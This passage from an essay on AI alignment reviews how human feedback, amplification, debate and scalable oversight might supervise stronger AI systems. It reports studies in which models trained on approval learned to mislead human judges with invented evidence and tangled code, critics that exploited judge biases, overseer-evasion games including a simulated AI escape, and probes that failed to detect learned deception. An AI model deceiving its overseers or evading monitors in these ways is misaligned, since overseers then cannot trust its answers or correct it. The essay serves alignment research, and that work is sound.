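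Suppose H's principle about the children's health produces 100,000 comparisons in this way. By the data processing inequality, they contain no more information about H than the principle does. Everything else comes from the model, including the judgment of whether a twenty-five-minute bus ride is a matter of health. The same model makes all 100,000 choices, so they are likely to be consistent, and any misreading of the principle will recur across them.

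Principles also give the least guidance on trade-offs. People easily agree that children's health and a family's savings both matter, but it is harder to decide what to do when protecting one means giving up some of the other. H could add numbers, exceptions and examples, but at some point H would be making individual judgements again.

To find out how well a constitution works as a channel, a developer would need to have H decide a set of cases without seeing the model's decisions, then compare H's decisions with the model's. It would also help to ask the model separately what the principle requires and what it would do. If the model misreads the principle, the developer needs to improve the text, whereas a model that reads it correctly but does something else needs different training. The cases should include some where the model's usual habits conflict with the principle, because otherwise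 a model that ignored the constitution could still score well.

### What a longer message cannot add

A learner uses its prior to interpret text. If H writes "too noisy" about lorries, the learner may think H means the neighbours and look for thick-walled flats on busy roads. A more capable learner usually guesses better. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, the advantage of learning from written feedback grew with model size, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than when it learned only from right or wrong. An untrained A[0] could not read a critique, so written feedback requires starting with a model that already knows a human language.

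Text also cannot convey what H did not observe, such as the lorries if H visited the first flat only at noon. But being asked to write may improve H's judgement, because someone who has to mark every bad passage reads more carefully than someone who only has to pick a winner. The request could also lead H to invent an opinion on the spot, as Armstrong feared.

People can be wrong about their own reasons, too. Suppose H chose the second flat because of its bright kitchen but writes that the school journey decided it. A learner that saw only the choice would keep several explanations open. A learner that also reads the stated reason becomes confident in the wrong explanation, so its estimate of H's values is worse and it will recommend dark flats next to schools.

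The remedy is to treat a stated reason as evidence and check it against what H does. If H says that the journey to school matters most and then repeatedly turns down flats near the school, the learner should trust the reason less. This check requires more choices from H, so comparisons remain useful even when H is willing to write out reasons.

### Information per hour

H's time is scarce, so a richer form of feedback is worth collecting only if it provides more information per hour. Marks and reasons added little time. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took 455 seconds to mark, explain and compare two answers, and 419 seconds just to compare them, presumably because reading took most of the time in both cases. If a comparison carries about 0.28 bits, as estimated earlier from people's consistency, an hour of plain comparisons gives about 2.4 bits. Collecting marks and reasons as well gives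 more information per hour if they add more than 0.024 bits per pair of answers. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators thought that stating an amount of money took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing, so the threshold for that form of feedback is similar.

A useful mark would easily exceed that amount. Identifying which of four equally likely passages contains the fault conveys two bits, though not all of that information is about H's values.

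*LILO* (2025) studies a method that searches for the option a person likes best in as few trials as possible. It finds that one written statement can be worth as many as 8 to 16 comparisons. Writing would then save time if a statement took less than about eight times as long as a comparison. *LILO* warns that the effort is hard to compare, because it depends on the question and on how complicated the person's preferences are.

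Plain comparisons can also become more efficient. Most studies of richer feedback use pairs of answers that a model has generated at random, and the learner gains little from many of them. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) pairs answers as in a Swiss-style chess tournament, where players with similar results meet, and favours pairs whose outcome should be most informative. It reports better results from substantially fewer judgements. Measured against these more efficient comparisons, marks and critiques would probably lose some of their advantage, but they would keep it for anything that no available pair of answers brings up.

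### Feedback that later systems can reinterpret

A comparison from the first round will provide much the same information in the tenth, but a later system may learn more from a sentence. A[1] might interpret "too noisy" as a complaint about the neighbours, while A[10], which has more information about cities and about H, might infer that H meant lorries. This is possible only if developers keep H's words. A[10] cannot recover what A[1] missed from the score that A[1] derived from them.

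Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, builds a scheme around this idea in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. He assumes that any piece of feedback may be wrong, and wants a system to be able to conclude that people meant something quite different from what they said. He also wants people to be able to correct the system whatever it has concluded. These aims conflict because a system allowed to reinterpret any feedback can also explain away an instruction to stop.

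Demski proposes applying the feedback in stages. The first stage takes human feedback literally and rejects any candidate system that violates it. The remaining systems then help judge the next stage's candidates, and they may interpret the feedback more intelligently. If people see the final system do something stupid, they add an objection to the original feedback and rerun the whole process, so their literal words always affect the result.

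People in this scheme also judge how a system reaches its answers, by labelling steps in its reasoning as acceptable or bad. Demski wants these judgements to cover the whole process, including the part that interprets feedback. H could then object to the missing question about the street at night and to the reasoning by which the system decided that "noisy" referred to the neighbours. Such judgements matter most when a bad method happens to give a good answer. Someone who looked only at the recommendation would give full marks to a system that chose the second flat because its advertisement came first in the list.

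Iterated amplification keeps a human at the centre of every round, which Demski thinks may make it safer but may limit it to problems that people know how to split. His own scheme lets the system improve on human methods of reasoning if human feedback allows it, but the risk grows with each stage. The scheme selects options with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a set. If a share c of the original options would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 1%, the limit is one in 10,000. If the next stage selects from options that carry this higher risk, its limit is one in 100, and after a third stage there is no guarantee. Demski hopes that better judgement at each stage could outweigh this, but he has no argument that it would, and he has come to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point.

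He also warns that a partly amplified system could stop listening to people on important matters where it is sure they are mistaken. Early in training, he would often restart the system from scratch with all the feedback in place, because he would not trust a half-trained system to understand new objections. Nobody has tested the scheme, so for now its value is as a description of what good feedback would have to allow.

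### Keeping the gain for more than one round

Wang and colleagues came closest to a full round of amplification and distillation with human critiques. They improved answers to about 22,000 requests with their critic and editor models, which stood in for H, and trained other models to produce the improved answers directly. One of the trained models rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain probably came from copying a better model, because the model that drafted the answers already scored 85.0 before any editing. Training the drafting model on the improved answers raised its score to 88.4. Wang and colleagues did not run a second round.

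In a second round, the system that interprets H's words would itself have changed, and its interpretation could drift. Hübotter and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run, in which the model being trained also interpreted the feedback. When they let the interpreter change freely, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% when they kept the interpreter fixed as it was at the start, and 50.6% when they let it improve but kept it close to the original. Iterated amplification would presumably also need an interpreter that changes slowly, and people would have to check periodically that it still interpreted their feedback correctly.

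H would also have to keep writing, because the principles that H wrote in the first round may not cover what A[10] can do.

Finally, whoever selects the training answers has to recognise the ones that feedback improved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took problems that a large model had fixed only because of feedback, and had a stronger language model compare each fixed answer with one that still had the problem. The stronger model picked the fixed answer 55% of the time when the errors were planted, but only 34% of the time when the problems came from complaints in real conversations, although models had also decided which of those answers counted as fixed, and human checkers often disagreed with them. The large model was also a less accurate judge on questions where it had needed feedback to find the error than on those where it had not (72% against 88%). If copies of A[n] chose which answers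 A[n+1] learned from, they could therefore discard many of H's corrections.

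## Can people check answers they could not have produced?

lucarade's essay argues that the human, H, faces a dilemma in deciding which answers are good enough to train the next system on. If H can verify everything the copies produce, the copies can't do much that H couldn't do alone, so amplification adds little. If H can't verify everything, hidden errors enter the training data and spread.

### Where checking is easy

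The first half of the dilemma fails wherever checking is easier than producing. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof took to find, and a person can run a program on test cases without knowing how to write it. Even unreliable help can be useful. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could talk to an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

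Christiano's scheme also has copies of A[n] help H check answers, which should make the team more capable than A[n+1]. lucarade objects that H is no more capable than the copies. H may therefore have to accept steps from them that H can't follow, along with any errors in those steps.

Tests also cover only part of most answers. If A[n] recommends the second flat, H can check the length of the journey to school on a map and the rent in the lease, but neither source settles how H should weigh one against the other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list tasks for which developers have no correct answers to check against, including open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values.

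Some alignment research has a measurable target. The weak-to-strong experiments, for example, score each training method. AI systems could then search for better methods, and people would only have to check the score. But the experimenters could compute the score because they chose tasks with known answers, so a high score is weak evidence that a method would work on the choice between the flats.

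### What a random sample can show

H doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of the answers were bad, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers were all good would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

If H checks 300 answers and finds no failure, H can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

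This limit covers only failures that H recognises. If H notices 35% of bad answers, 300 clean checks show only that the failure rate is below about 1% / 0.35 = 2.9%. If H never notices a certain kind of failure, such as a recommendation that ignores lorries nobody mentioned, H can't learn how common it is from any number of clean checks. The sample also has to come from the questions that matter, because 300 good answers about flats are only weak evidence that answers about city planning will be good.

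Training on H's verdicts makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error H can see and another 10% contain one H can't. Training may remove all the visible errors and leave the others. H would then approve every answer, although one in nine or ten would still be wrong. H would go from catching half of the wrong answers to catching none.

### Training on approval

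Training can also turn visible errors into hidden ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to earn high ratings from automatic stand-ins for human judges. Some models answered questions about long texts, and another wrote programs. People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the text. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

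After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. They also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
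| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models that answered questions learned to pick misleading quotations and invent convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Models trained to give correct answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

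The models were small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check only a few examples can be misled in the same way. H's 300 checks that found no errors are therefore least informative about a system that learned from H's approval.

People can also fail to notice that an adviser is always wrong if they never learn the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they weren't told, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time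 and the unreliable one 48%. It is easy to tell someone the correct answer to a physics question, but a family choosing a flat may find out that the advice was bad only after living there for a year, and may never find out that another flat would have suited them better.

### AI critics

A second AI system can look for errors that H would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics sometimes made up problems. One of these studies also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A critic can therefore improve along with the system it criticises, but it may not keep up.

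Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than both the critic and the system that wrote the answer. The judge, the critic and the answering system were all language models, and the tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles.

1. The stronger model proposes an answer.
2. A critic reads it, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. The two write further arguments.
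4. The weaker model decides whether the answer is right.

For comparison, the judge also saw answers that only the proposer defended. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers, and nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement.

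In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less after seeing a critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but H would face the same danger. While a critique gives H something to check, it does harm if H trusts it instead of checking.

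*Prover-verifier training* makes the answers easier to check instead of helping the judge:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write right solutions that the verifier accepts. In another role, it learns to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

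The verifier needs solutions that someone already knows to be right or wrong. Developers have these for school mathematics but not for the choice between the flats. Elasky and colleagues also point out that the method aims for easy-to-follow reasoning, not directly for true conclusions.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can always point out the flaw.

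*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library, and says that the library in use differs from its documentation. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

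Beth Barnes, who then worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both methods split a hard question into easier ones, but a debate follows only the branch that the debaters disagree about. If each question has ten subquestions and the splitting goes five levels deep, amplification may have to answer 100,000 questions at the lowest level, while a debate reaches one of them in five steps.

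Recent trials with human judges are moderately encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of a stronger model, but a single AI adviser arguing for one statement did not help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

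A judge who is right 57.6% of the time still provides a very weak signal. If the errors fall equally on both sides, each verdict provides about 0.017 bits of information on which statement is true, far less than the 0.28 bits estimated earlier for a comparison. A weighted vote among several judges was right 65.3% of the time, which gives about 0.07 bits per group verdict. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

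People judging a debate can still respond to style instead of substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 369 human judges in which manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

AI judges give mixed results. In the COVID-19 study, models imitating particular kinds of people judged debates more accurately than the people did (78.5% versus 70.1%). In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. Most of the weaker models did not gain nearly as much as people did. Developers who want copies of A[n] to judge in place of H would have to test whether debate helps those copies.

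### Training with debate

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems to test what happens when models train to win debates, which judging finished debates doesn't show. One model wrote solutions and, in a second role, criticised them. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the outcome.

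Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and did not then fall. The best accuracy without a critic was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

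The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. They contrast their result with a study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit also makes subtle problems harder to explain, and an objection about values may need more explanation than one about an arithmetic error.

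### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but neither can find its prime factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible prime factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which. If the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten, and then does so once more, the honest debater has one chance in a thousand of picking the false claim every time. This problem, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, also arose in earlier experiments with people.

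The same problem threatens amplification. If a copy divides a task so that the error could be in any of a thousand pieces, H may know the conclusion is wrong and still approve every piece H looks at.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
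2. The prover splits its argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward if the new probabilities point in the direction it named, and loses if they point the other way.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
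6. At the end, a human judges a very small claim, which settles the last and largest reward.

In the large-number example, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover will probably pick a range without a factor, so the estimator's probability will be off by only 10 percentage points. At the next level, it will be off by about one point. The prover can't show that the estimator made a serious mistake, so it earns almost nothing for its false claim. An honest prover who knows the answers to the subclaims can expose an estimator who gives those subclaims the wrong probabilities.

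The method works only if the prover has a *stable* argument, one in which small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A 1% doubt about each study adds up to at most a 4% doubt about the claim, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong at once to overturn the majority. But if an argument has 100 steps and fails if any step fails, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but makes it less useful.

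Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can succeed with computation comparable to the prover's, provided each question splits into only a few subclaims. Their bound on the computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, though a practical estimator might need less computation. They have since corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proof also treats the human's judgement of the last small claim as the truth. If the human misjudges how much quiet matters to the family, even a perfect debate will lead to an answer based on that mistake.

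### Chains of overseers

Amplification repeats oversight many times, and the risk of failure adds up over the rounds. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this risk using four games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. Depending on the game, the overseer has to identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a hidden malfunction in a program, or stop a fictional AI system from escaping. The researchers rated language models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven.

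From these ratings, they predicted how often overseers could supervise a system with a general ability 400 points above their own. The predictions were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden malfunction, 9.4% for the escape and 51.7% for debate. Debate's figure is higher only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The predictions were even lower for larger gaps.

These figures already assume the best number of stages. In each stage, a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer in the next stage, and every stage has to succeed. More stages make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues' formula gives these chances of success for a total gap of 400 points, if skill at the game rises in step with general ability:

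| If overseer and system had equal general ability | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither would have an advantage | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| The overseer would be 400 points ahead at the game | 50% | 58% | 52% |

Splitting progress into many small rounds therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally able, and even then, too many rounds do harm. For the hidden malfunctions, greater general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote code that worked at all.

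The calculation treats the stages as independent. In amplification, an error that A[n] passes to A[n+1] could make the next stage fail too, or could be noticed and fixed there. The models also tried to defeat oversight only because they were instructed to, and the games were simple. For any proposed scheme, it is more useful to ask whether the overseer has an advantage at equal ability, and how large it is, than to apply these percentages.

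### What the system knows

An overseer may need to know how a system reached its answer in order to check it. Suppose H asks for an original bedtime story and the system copies one from an obscure book. Even a very capable overseer would have to search a huge number of books to detect the copying, but a record of the system's computation might show where the story came from. Christiano's informed oversight, part of his answer to the X-and-only-X problem, would give the overseer access to this kind of information.

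Asking the system is not enough, because a model may represent things that people can't reliably train it to report, since they can't check the reports. Christiano calls this *inaccessible information*. For example, a developer can train a model to predict what tenants will write in a survey after a year, because the surveys eventually come in. The model may predict well by representing whether the tenants are happy. But if the developer asks it whether the tenants are happy, the developer can only compare its answer with what they write. A model that reports the tenants' happiness and a model that reports what they would say about it could get the same score in every case the developer can check. The two models would give different answers about tenants who have been persuaded that they like their flat, and H most needs the truth in those cases.

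Researchers can try to read such information from a model's internal activity with a *probe*, a small classifier that detects signs of a particular trait. Wen and colleagues tested a probe on their programming model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, and it did little better than guessing at identifying flawed programs. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave after a certain trigger. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that results from training on human approval.

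Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of a hidden purpose. This helps only as far as the text reflects what produced the answer. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to an overseer, the reasoning could become as misleading as the answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues hid both debaters' reasoning from the judge, so the judge could not directly reward them for making it look better. Developers could likewise read the reasoning to investigate a system without using it to set the reward, though this would not guarantee that the text was accurate.

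### A filter for answers

A learner can infer more about H's values from a verdict when checking shows H what is at stake. Suppose one parent would pay a lot for a quiet street and another doesn't mind noise. If both see only the listing, both approve the cheap flat on the lorry route, and the learner can't tell from their verdicts how they differ. If a critic mentions the lorries, the parent who wants quiet rejects the flat and the other still approves it. The learner can now get up to one bit from each verdict about how much that parent values quiet. That bit comes from the parent, but the critic has to know or suspect that the lorries matter.

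Most checks give the learner no new information about H. If a critic points out that an answer gives the wrong rent, H rejects the answer, but so would any other parent. The rejection only keeps an error out of the training data. Researchers also know that critics and debaters can catch errors of this kind, because nearly all the experiments used questions with right answers. Nobody has shown to the same standard that debate helps people make better trade-offs between rent and sleep, and measuring this would require better judgements to compare theirs with.

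A filter also can't add a consideration that every candidate answer leaves out, unless H or a critic supplies it. But critics and automatic tests could check rents and journey times, leaving H more time to visit flats, explain choices and decide cases where two sensible parents would disagree.
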